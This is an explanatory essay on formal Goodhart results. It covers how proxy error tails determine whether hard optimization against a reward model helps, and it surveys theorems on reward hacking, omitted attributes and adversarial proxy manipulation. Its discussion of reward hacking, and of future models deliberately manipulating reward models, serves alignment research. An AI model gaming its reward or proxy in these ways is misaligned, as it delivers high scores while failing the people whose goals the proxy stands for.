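# Heavy-tailed and light-tailed proxy error: what formal Goodhart results do and do not show

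## What is the worry about optimizing an imperfect proxy?

Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 as a claim about statistical regularities, which he expected to collapse once people tried to use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find the pattern in economics, public policy, school admission tests, scientific peer review and content recommendation on social networks. An example from Arbital's AI alignment article *Goodhart's Curse* is IBM's old practice of paying programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write longer programs and so weakened whatever link the line count had to productivity.

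Goodhart's law matters for AI because developers train systems by raising a score, and nobody can write down a score that captures everything people want. In several theorems, the result of hard optimization depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large margin. These theorems bear on an older, less formal worry that a capable optimizer of an imperfect score will find outcomes that score well but are bad.

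### Goal, proxy and error

Take a group that wants good plans for a research project and has people rate the drafts. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum essay that its authors later expanded into a research paper, works with a case of this kind. The goal, V, is what the group really wants, here the true quality of a plan; some writers speak of true utility or true reward. The proxy, U, is the measurable score that stands in for the goal, here the human rating. The error, X, is the difference between them, X = U − V, so that

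U = V + X.

A plan whose true quality is 3 and whose rating is 7 carries an error of 4.

The equation is true by definition, because X is defined as U minus V. A theorem adds an assumption when it requires X to be independent of V, meaning that a plan's true quality gives no information about how wrong its rating is. According to the essay, this is doubtful for real plans, because complicated plans tend to have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate. Even if ratings correlate highly with quality across all the plans people have written, they may be poor guides to quality among the few highest-rated plans, which are the only ones hard selection keeps.

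### The four premises

The informal worry has no canonical statement. Its parts come mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who coined the term "Goodhart's curse", and from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. The proxy departs from the goal somewhere.
2. Strong optimization of the proxy tends to land on the places where the proxy is too high.
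3. A capable optimizer reaches situations unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy.
4. The goal often fares badly in those situations.

Few people dispute that proxies depart from goals. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017), Russell argues that a system's objective may not match human values perfectly because those values are at best very difficult to pin down. One response is to have the system treat its score as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and be careful wherever the uncertainty is large. Arbital replies that the programmers must still define what the score is an estimate of, and that this definition can also be wrong. Suppose they define human values by reference to human brains. A system that knows little about brains will treat a shouted "stop!" as evidence about its target. But if a later system has scanned a brain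 and concluded that the definition favours giving people heroin, the shouting gives it no further evidence about that target.

The second premise rests on a statistical effect that isn't specific to AI. If an item is worth $10 to every bidder at an auction, and each bids $10 plus a random error that averages zero, the winner's error is probably positive. Decision analysts extended this to any choice among estimates and named it the optimizer's curse. Arbital gives an example with ten actions, five of which have a true value of $10 and estimates with a standard deviation of $2. The other five have a true value of −$20 and estimates with a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions roughly nine times in ten. The effect grows with the number of options, because the largest of a thousand errors is usually larger than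 the largest of ten. Searching for high values of U is enough to produce it, even if the optimizer has no malice.

A standard correction is to start from a prior belief about how good the options are and discount high estimates more when their variance is higher. This works if the prior and the variances are right, but a wide enough search will also find the options for which they are wrong.

Arbital's *Context disaster* is the main source for the third premise. Here, a V of 0 is the value of not running the system. While the system can choose only from a narrow set of policies, the policy with the highest expected U has an expected V above 0. Once it can choose from a wider set, a different policy has the highest expected U, and that policy's expected V is below 0, even though the proxy has not changed. Arbital illustrates this with a system trained to produce smiles. A weak system can do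 so only by being useful to people. A stronger one has other options, such as drugs, or covering everything within reach with microscopic smiley faces.

The obvious objection, described by the philosopher John Danaher, is that rigorous trials in a constrained environment should show whether a system is safe before its release. Arbital compares such trials to drawing samples from a barrel, which supports statistical guarantees about that barrel but not about a different one, although the second may resemble the first. People disagree about how closely conditions after release resemble the trials. According to *Sharp left turn discourse*, optimists hold that a robust motivation to be helpful can guide a system through a wide variety of situations, while pessimists doubt that the motivation will survive repeated changes in the system's ideas and available options. In the running example, the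 raters have shown that they can judge plans by human authors, but nobody has yet shown how well they judge plans produced by a far wider search.

The worry depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the least secure. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave the best-known argument for this premise. If a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. For example, a plan that raters judge only on speed and cost might reach the top of the list by giving up safety entirely.

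At least two forum essays dispute the claim that an optimizer will push the variables left out of its objective to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the claim when maximizing the stated variables pushes them to values that would not arise naturally, but finds it less clear when the stated variables need only take plausible values. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extremes are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. In both objections, whether extremes occur depends on the task and on how hard the system optimizes. Russell's claim allows for this, since he says only that it happens "often".

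*The reverse Goodhart problem* argues that a difference between a goal V and its proxy U is not enough to show that optimizing U will harm V. Any goal V has a mirror image, V′ = 2U − V, which is equally complicated and has the same proxy. The plan with quality 3 and rating 7 has a mirror-image quality of 11, so its rating is 4 too high for V and 4 too low for V′. Optimizing U therefore gives a worse result than expected under one goal and a better result than expected under the other. Showing that V will suffer requires some further fact about human values, and the essay mentions their fragility as a candidate.

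Arbital describes such an asymmetry in the smile example. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, though only a tiny fraction of those physically possible, whereas maximizing smiles would produce no happiness. But the same article says that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for the curse "in a convincing way", and it gives a counterexample from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. If goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice, and its true value will probably be very high, though lower than its score. So the first two premises can both hold while optimization still helps, at least when the proxy's only flaw is noise, which is one of several ways a proxy can fail.

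### Three models of optimization

A theorem about "hard optimization" needs a definition of the term, and three are in common use. All three start from a base model, also called the reference policy, which generates outputs before any optimization against the proxy.

The simplest way to model optimization is conditioning. One takes everything the base model might produce, discards whatever has a score U below a threshold t, and computes the average true quality V of the rest, written E[V | U ≥ t]. Raising t means optimizing harder. In the plans example, this means picking at random from all drafts rated at least t.

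Developers can use best-of-n in practice. The base model writes n plans, the raters or a scoring model score them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means harder optimization.

The third model is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual method for training chat assistants on human feedback. People first judge a collection of outputs. Developers train a reward model on those judgments, a model that scores new outputs and so serves as the proxy U. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, and charge it for moving away from the base model. The measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the base model π₀ produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the optimized model π produces it with probability π(y), the divergence is

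KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

summed over all outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero only when the two models produce every output with the same probability. Training then aims to maximize E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where the number β sets the price of moving away. A small β permits harder optimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the main purpose of the penalty as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model, by keeping outputs close to the kind on which it was trained.

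KL divergence also puts the other two methods on the same scale. Keeping the top hundredth of outputs multiplies the probability of each output kept by 100, which gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n if no two outputs tie, so best-of-100 gives about 3.6 nats. Methods with the same divergence can still produce different results. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites experiments in which reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a given level of optimization, and treats conditioning as a simplification of what training does.

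### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of very large values, P(X > x) for large x. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition, under which X is heavy-tailed if e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s > 0. This means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than every exponential. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal distribution, the exponential distribution, and every bounded distribution. Some theorems need the stricter condition that the tail falls faster than every exponential, which the normal distribution meets but the exponential does not.

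The standard normal distribution and Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom both have a bell-shaped curve around zero. Kwa and colleagues use this t-distribution, which is heavy-tailed, to illustrate their first theorem. The tails of the two distributions compare as follows.

| Probability of exceeding | Standard normal | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 14 |
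| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 130 |
| 10 | 8 in 10²⁴ | about 1 in 1,000 |

Much of the gap at 10 comes from the greater spread of the t-distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.73. A normal variable with the same standard deviation would exceed 10 about four times in a billion. The t variable exceeds 10 more than 200,000 times as often. That ratio is due only to the shape of the tail, and it grows at higher thresholds.

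The effect of optimization depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. About 1 in 40,000 standard normal values above 10 also exceeds 11, compared with about three in four of the t values above 10. If rating errors behave like the t-distribution, plans with even larger errors are not much rarer than plans with very large ones, so a search for ever higher ratings can get them from error alone. If errors behave like the normal distribution, each further point of error is much harder to find than the last, and under the right assumptions some of the increase in ratings has to come from true quality.

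A reward model that reads texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so its errors are bounded and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat errors as heavy-tailed in effect when the errors reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

Researchers can try to measure the tails of a proxy's error, and they can track how true quality changes as they optimize against a reward model. They might find that the errors are light-tailed, or that quality declines gradually instead of collapsing. But the first finding would cover only one distribution of outputs, in practice that of a particular base model, and the second would cover only the range of optimization tested. The informal worry is about what a more capable optimizer would find outside both, so it is unclear which of the four premises, if any, either finding would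 refute.

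## In what different ways can a proxy fail under optimization?

Proxies can fail in ways other than noise. In a 2017 forum essay, Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these into subtypes and gives most of them a small formal model. In these models, a regulator (whoever sets the target) cares about V but can act only on U. In the simplest case, the regulator optimizes by conditioning on a high U.

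### Four mechanisms

Regressional failure, which includes the optimizer's curse, happens because selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. The formal model is U = V + X, where X is normally distributed noise. Suppose that the quality of research plans and the error in their ratings vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A plan rated 4 points above average then has an expected quality 2 points above average, and the other 2 points are error. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the expected quality is only 0.8 points above average. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no choice of measure avoids this effect, because any inexact measure departs from the goal in the tail. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, nevertheless says it seems the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian discounting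 corrects for it.

Thomas and Kwa describe *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* as a study of regressional failure, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang also start from independent error. When error is independent of V, conditioning on a high score can never push the average V below what it was before selection, because an outcome with a high V needs less help from error to reach the threshold than one with a low V. With heavy-tailed errors, the average can still fall all the way back to its value before selection, so regressional failure is easy to overcome only if the tails are thin enough.

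In extremal failure, the highest scores come from a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the proxy was too simple from the start, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Suppose raters have seen only short plans and have learned to give one point per page, while the true quality of a plan with s pages is s − 0.05s². The proxy looks accurate for short plans because the omitted term, 0.05s², is small. A two-page plan gets a rating of 2 and has a quality of 1.8. But a twenty-page plan gets a rating of 20 and has a quality of 0, and at thirty pages the quality is −15.

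The relationship between U and V can also change, so that V = U + x for scores up to a threshold a, and V = U + y above it. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, so its readings no longer relate to wind damage as they did in ordinary weather. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that a sharp change in behaviour is harder to anticipate.

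A limit on what is physically possible can have the same effect. Suppose the goal V and the proxy U are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The expected V is then about 2.4 when U is 3, and it rises as U rises. Now suppose that only combinations with U² + V² ≤ 25 can exist. When U is 4.5, V can't exceed about 2.2. Mild selection on U therefore raises V, but selecting the highest possible U, which is 5, returns V to its average, because V must then be 0.

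Causal failure arises when someone acts to raise the score instead of selecting among existing cases. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the score directly without teaching them anything. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills changes a shared cause of the scores on two different tests. The students may do better on both, but the scores will probably correlate less than before, because only other factors still link them. Someone can also fix a variable that lies between goal and proxy, which makes the two independent. These failures can happen even to someone who starts with a correct model. For example, a correct model of wind speeds can become wrong once a company has used it to build enough windmills.

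By this definition, choosing the highest-rated plan from a set of finished plans can't cause a causal failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) uses the term more broadly. In its example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting for a high score produces longer answers that are no better. Gao et al. expect this to look like regressional failure in experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify it as regressional or extremal failure, since nobody has intervened on anything.

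Adversarial failure requires a second agent with its own goal, W. In one model, the agent knows the regulator will select for high U = V + X, so it first selects for high values of the product W·X. This leaves states in which W and X are both strongly positive or both strongly negative. When the regulator then selects for high U, the states that survive tend to have positive X, and therefore positive W. For example, a scientist who wants work for his own laboratory could submit plans that favour it when they are unusually persuasive, and plans that favour other laboratories when they are unusually clumsy. Raters who choose the top-rated plans would then unknowingly serve his interests.

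The regulator can also create the conflict by rewarding agents for raising the proxy. In a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Formally, the reward adds U to the agent's existing goal, and the agent raises U through a cause that the regulator overlooked. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial failure, because their 2022 models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their results might not hold for models that could do so.

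*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that, of the four categories, "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for theorems on independent error, because independent noise exists whether or not anyone tries to control anything. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the mechanisms often occur together, so a real failure may belong to more than one category.

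### A goal with more parts than the proxy

Russell's argument about unconstrained variables concerns a proxy that leaves out part of the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned a case of this kind into a theorem. They describe the state of the world as a list s of L attributes, such as the revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being that a content recommendation system produces. The model has five assumptions:

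- The goal V(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The proxy U(s) is continuous, depends on fewer than L attributes, and rises with each of those.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so that all attributes draw on one budget.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The optimizer can take any path through feasible states, as long as U approaches its highest feasible value or grows without limit.

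Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is that otherwise the optimizer could slightly reduce an omitted attribute, use the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy includes, and so raise U, which means the final state would not have had the highest score.

An omitted attribute reaching its lowest value isn't necessarily disastrous, so the second theorem adds a condition. For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ u must be compact, which in this setting means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must either make it infeasible or lower V below u. This condition holds if and only if, for any u, any proxy of the type described and any omitted attribute, a low enough lower bound on that attribute guarantees that optimization eventually brings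 V down to u or lower. The result holds for any choice of optimization algorithm.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example that makes the theorem easier to judge. The goal is V = x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the proxy is U = x. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a V of about 6.6. An optimizer that starts with both at 3 can raise x to about 3.58 without lowering y, which raises V from 6 to almost 6.6. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y, and it ends with x at about 4.25, y at 0 and V at about 4.25.

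That result depends heavily on the starting point and the lower bound. Starting with both attributes at 2, the same optimization raises V from 4 to 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7. Neth concludes that the compactness condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only when the lower bounds are low, and in practice they might not be. He also finds it too strong, because it excludes every goal with a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimizing a proxy can do harm under such a goal too. He bases his own account on a simpler idea, that the best feasible states don't have all the omitted attributes at their minimum.

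In Neth's example the error is X = U − V = −y, which always lies between about −4.25 and 0. The error is bounded and therefore light-tailed, yet V can end lower than it started. This happens because the budget makes the highest-scoring options the least beautiful, so the error is not independent of the goal.

The most direct objection to the model is that its budget assumption rules out positive-sum gains. People often improve things by removing waste or settling a dispute to everyone's benefit, and this need not reduce anything else they value. If a model assumes that trade-offs are unavoidable, it is unsurprising that neglecting one side of the trade-off leads to bad outcomes.

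As stated, this is too strong. The budget is an inequality, so an optimizer that starts below the limit can improve everything at once. In Neth's example, both attributes can rise from 3 to 3.3. But the model does not allow such gains to continue forever. Once the budget is used up, an optimizer of U must reduce y to increase x, so positive-sum gains delay the loss but don't prevent it. The fact that every action uses some time or energy supports the assumption that improvements use up some of the budget, but not that the budget is fixed. If new technology kept enlarging the budget, V could keep rising even with beauty at its minimum.

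I think a more serious weakness, at least for current systems, is the model's assumption that the optimizer can change each attribute separately.

Real actions usually affect many attributes together, and it may be hard to raise some of the things people value without raising others. While a system can't separate them, it will do little harm by ignoring a few. A more capable system might be able to raise some without the others, and ignoring those others would then start to do harm.

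Both theorems concern a fixed proxy optimized to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that other arrangements do better. If the optimizer holds every omitted attribute constant, gains in U are also gains in V, though this is difficult when nobody has a full list of what the proxy omits. People can also revise the proxy as they go, rewarding whichever attributes currently add the most to V per unit of budget. If happiness (x) is at 2 and beauty (y) is at 3, for example, they would reward happiness until it caught up. Revising the proxy guarantees improvement only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

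### When one reward can rise while another falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped the budget and asked when it is possible at all for a proxy to rise while the goal falls. They work with reinforcement learning in a finite environment, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Write J_U(π) and J_V(π) for the expected total of proxy and goal under policy π. The pair U and V is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

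J_U(π) < J_U(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement in the expected proxy can make the expected goal worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot never acts at random, but hackable if it can. For example, if the robot switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, the proxy rises from 0 to 0.5 while the goal falls from 1 to 0.5.

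The main theorem generalizes this. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward has one direction of steepest increase in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, because that set still allows movement in every direction. If the list of policies is finite, every goal has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, but a developer's actual proxy may not be one of them.

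Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers can't safely optimize them. They also call their definition "arguably too strict", which weakens the conclusion considerably. The definition doesn't depend on how large a loss is or how likely an optimizer is to find it. For example, if the proxy gives the robot 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, even though the robot gets the highest score by cleaning the whole house, which is what the owner wants.

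*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to the base model. The proxy must correlate with the goal under the base model's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves less of the goal than the base model did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw's definition doesn't count the robot with the 0.99 kitchen as a case of reward hacking. It also excludes catastrophic Goodhart under independent error, because the expected goal value returns to the base model's level but doesn't fall below it.

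Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, compare the result with the best value the goal can take. They call the outcome benign if the expected goal still approaches its maximum while its correlation with the proxy fades, weak if the expected goal stays below the maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. In Neth's example, the final V of 4.25 is below the maximum whatever the starting point, but it is a loss only for someone who started at 6. The table therefore compares the worst outcomes with the situation before optimization.

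| Model | Kind of failure | Key assumption | Worst outcome allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise (Manheim and Garrabrant) | Regressional | Error is normal and independent of the goal | V rises, but by less than U |
| Independent error with any tail (Kwa and colleagues) | Regressional | Error is independent of the goal | Under conditioning, V returns to its average before selection |
| Change in regime (Manheim and Garrabrant) | Extremal | The relationship changes above some score | V falls, with no stated limit |
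| Direct manipulation of the score (Manheim and Garrabrant) | Causal | Someone sets U without affecting V | U rises and V gains nothing |
| Selection by a second agent (Manheim and Garrabrant) | Adversarial | The agent knows the proxy and selects first | Selection on U serves the agent's goal, with no stated limit on the harm to V |
| Omitted attributes (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Closest to extremal | Fixed proxy, shared budget, compactness | V falls below any given level if the lower bounds are low enough |
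| Hackable pair (Skalse and colleagues) | Any | Policies can use any probabilities | V falls by an unspecified amount |
| Correlated proxy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Any | Proxy correlates with the goal under the base model | V falls below the base model's level, with no stated limit |

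## If error is independent of the goal, when does hard selection stop helping?

Suppose that true quality V and rating error X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0. The expected quality of a plan with rating t is then

E[V | U = t] = t·Var(V)/Var(U), where Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X).

This is a straight line with a positive slope, so the goal rises with the proxy without limit. When the variances are equal, the slope is one half, as in an example from Eric Neyman's forum essay *How much do you believe your results?*.

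The formula follows from the most probable way to divide t between quality and error. The probability density of V = v together with X = t − v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2Var(V) − (t − v)²/2Var(X)).

Because the exponent of a normal density contains a square, one very large value is much less probable than two moderate ones. The most probable split of a high rating between quality and error is therefore in proportion to their variances. Raising the rating t moves the whole distribution of quality V upwards without changing its spread. With other distributions, the split can be very different.

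### How an extreme score divides between quality and error

On a plot of quality V against error X, all plans with rating t lie on the diagonal line X + V = t. If X and V are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the contours of equal probability density are circles, and the most probable point on the line is where error and quality are equal. At t = 6, an error of 3 with a quality of 3 is about 8,000 times as probable as an error of 6 with a quality of 0.

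If each density is instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), which has heavy tails, the contours bend inwards, like the sides of a four-pointed star, and the most probable points on the diagonal are close to the two axes. At t = 100, an error of 100 with a quality of 0 is about 63 times as probable as an even split. For densities proportional to exp(−|x|ᶜ), the contours switch from bending inwards to bending outwards as c rises past 1. At c = 1, the tails are exponential, the contours are straight, and every division of t into two positive parts is equally probable.

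*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) traces this pattern to a 1961 paper by Bruno de Finetti on rejecting outliers, and takes names for its two cases from a textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart. Under the "conspiracy principle", an extreme sum of light-tailed parts usually has many causes. For example, if a random group of people has a high average height, each of them is probably tall. Under the "catastrophe principle", an extreme sum of heavy-tailed parts usually has one cause. If the group has a high average number of Twitter followers, one member probably has an enormous number and the rest have ordinary numbers.

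If quality and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected quality of a plan with a very high rating t is still t/2, as it was with two equal normal distributions. But about half of such plans are superb, and the other half are ordinary plans with a huge error. If error has the heavier tail, nearly all plans with very high ratings are ordinary.

Expected quality can therefore rise with the rating at first and then fall. In Cunningham's example, an experiment compares two versions of a product. An effect of +2%, with a margin of error of 1%, is persuasive, but +50% with the same margin suggests that somebody set up the experiment wrongly.

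When V is normal with a mean of 0, a standard identity called Tweedie's formula shows where the turn comes:

E[V | U = t] = −Var(V) · (d/dt) log f(t),

where f is the density of the ratings. Expected quality rises as long as log f falls more and more steeply, and drops once log f begins to flatten out. With a normal error it never flattens. With an error that follows Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the slope of log f is close to −4/t at high ratings. If V has a variance of 1, expected quality is then about 0.4 at a rating of 10 and about 0.04 at a rating of 100.

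### When heavy-tailed error cancels the gain

Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about conditioning, in which the optimizer keeps everything that scores at least t. The unfavourable one, their Theorem 5, has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that if X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of the error, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
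- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so in the limit, hard selection does no better on average than picking plans at random.

The ratio of 2 in the third condition reflects the catastrophe principle for two draws. When the sum is very large, it is almost always because one draw is very large, and either draw can be the large one. This condition is slightly stricter than having heavy tails, but the common heavy-tailed distributions meet it, including the lognormal, all power laws, and distributions whose tails fall like exp(−xᵃ) with a between 0 and 1.

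The fourth condition requires more than a lighter tail for V. Suppose that P(X > t) falls like t⁻³ and P(V > t) falls like t⁻³·⁵. Error has the heavier tail, but the condition fails because the ratio of the two tails falls only like t⁻⁰·⁵. At a threshold of 10,000, about 1 in 100 of the surviving plans is rated highly because of its quality. These plans have quality above 10,000, so they raise the average quality of the survivors by more than 100. As the threshold rises, the expected value of V goes to infinity, even though almost every selected plan is ordinary. For two power laws, Theorem 5 applies only if the exponent of V's tail exceeds that of X's tail by more than 1.

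The proof treats E[V | U ≥ t] as a weighted average of V, in which a plan of quality v has the weight

P(X > t − v)/P(X > t).

If every weight were 1, the result would be exactly E[V]. With t-distributed error (3 degrees of freedom) and a threshold of 10, a plan of quality 1 has 1.36 times the weight of a plan of quality 0. At a threshold of 100, the factor is about 1.03. With standard normal error and a threshold of 10, it would be about 15,000. So when error is heavy-tailed, the weights barely depend on quality, at least among ordinary plans. To handle the other plans, the proof picks a boundary h that grows slowly with the threshold t and splits the range of V into four regions.

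| Region | If t = 25 and h = 4 | Why it has little effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| V ≤ −h | Below −4 | Such low values are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer |
| −h < V < h | −4 to 4 | The tail of X is nearly flat over this distance, so all weights are close to 1 |
| h ≤ V ≤ t − h | 4 to 21 | V and X must both be fairly large, which is much rarer than one huge error |
| V > t − h | Above 21 | V must supply almost the whole score, which its lighter tail makes too rare |

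In the last two regions, V can be large, so a small probability alone doesn't make their contributions negligible. In the third region, V is at most t, and the proof shows that the region's probability shrinks faster than P(X > t)/t. Multiplying that probability by t bounds the contribution, which therefore vanishes relative to P(X > t). In the fourth region, V has no upper limit, and the contribution depends on t·P(V > t) plus the area under V's tail beyond t. Both terms are negligible relative to P(X > t) only because p is greater than 1.

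### When very thin tails keep selection useful

The favourable result, Theorem 6, also assumes that V and X are independent. It requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t), the chance that an error above t also exceeds t + 1, to approach 0 as t grows. This makes the tail of X fall faster than every exponential and rules out tails that fall in widely spaced jumps. V needs only a finite mean and no upper limit, so its tail can be arbitrarily thin. Under these conditions, E[V | U > t] grows without limit as t increases.

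The proof starts with any quality level c, say 50. Among the plans that pass the threshold, it compares those with a quality below c to those with a quality above c + 1. A plan in the lower group needs an error of more than t − c, while one in the higher group passes with an error of t − c − 1 or less. The ratio of the lower group to the higher group is therefore at most

[P(X > t − c)/P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c)/P(V > c + 1)].

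The first factor approaches 0 by assumption and the second is fixed, so their product approaches 0. A few terrible plans in the lower group can't pull down the overall average either, because selection under independence never lowers that group's average quality. Once t is high enough, the average quality of all surviving plans exceeds c. Since c could be any number, the average grows without bound as t increases.

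Exponential error fails this condition even though its tails count as light, so independent, light-tailed error isn't enough for unlimited improvement under conditioning. If P(X > x) = e^(−λx), the ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays at e^(−λ) for every positive t, however large. Suppose quality is standard normal and error is exponential with λ = 1. As the threshold rises, the relative weight of a plan of quality v approaches e^v times its original value, and expected quality approaches 1. Plans of quality 5 and 10 exist, but raising an already high threshold makes them almost no more common among the selected plans.

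If quality has the heavier tail, one can swap V and X in Theorem 5. If V is subexponential and X has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected error among the selected plans returns to its ordinary average, and almost all of a very high score is true quality. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* argues similarly that heavily discounting high estimates for charitable interventions makes sense only if the spread of true quality is of the same order as the noise, which the commenter says is almost never the case when quality is fat-tailed. How much to trust a high rating therefore depends on both tails, and measuring the error alone may not settle it.

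Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with n from 1 to 65,536, averaging over 100 trials. They gave quality a standard deviation of 2 and, where the error distribution had a finite standard deviation, set it to 1. In those cases, the correlation between rating and quality was about 0.89. With normal error, the quality of the chosen sample rose steadily with n. With lognormal or t-distributed error, it usually rose at first, then began to decline at an n between about 100 and 1,000. In one combination, where error had 5 degrees of freedom and quality had 10, the chosen sample's quality peaked only near the end of the tested range. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never helped noticeably.

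### Three outcomes when quality has a maximum

Theorem 6 needs a goal without an upper limit, but many goals have one. An answer to a mathematics problem, for example, can't be better than correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied independent error when V lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. They found that the outcome depends on how steeply the error's density p falls at large values, as measured by

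s(x) = −(d/dx) log p(x).

Suppose a plan has a rating of 20. It could have a quality of 0 and an error of 20, or a quality of 1 and an error of 19. The smaller error is more probable by a factor of roughly e^s(20), so a large s makes a high rating strong evidence of quality, while an s close to 0 makes it almost no evidence at all. If s(x) approaches a limit L as x grows, and V has some chance of coming arbitrarily close to its maximum, there are three possible outcomes:

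- L is infinite, as with normal error. The expected goal approaches its maximum.
- L is positive and finite, as with exponential or Laplace error (the Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides). The expected goal approaches a plateau at E[V·e^(LV)]/E[e^(LV)], which lies between its original mean and its maximum.
- L is 0, as with Student's t, power-law and lognormal error. The expected goal returns to its original mean.

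For example, suppose half of all plans are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The odds that a plan with rating t is good are then p(t − 1)/p(t), which gives the following probabilities.

| Rating | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
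| 100 | Practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

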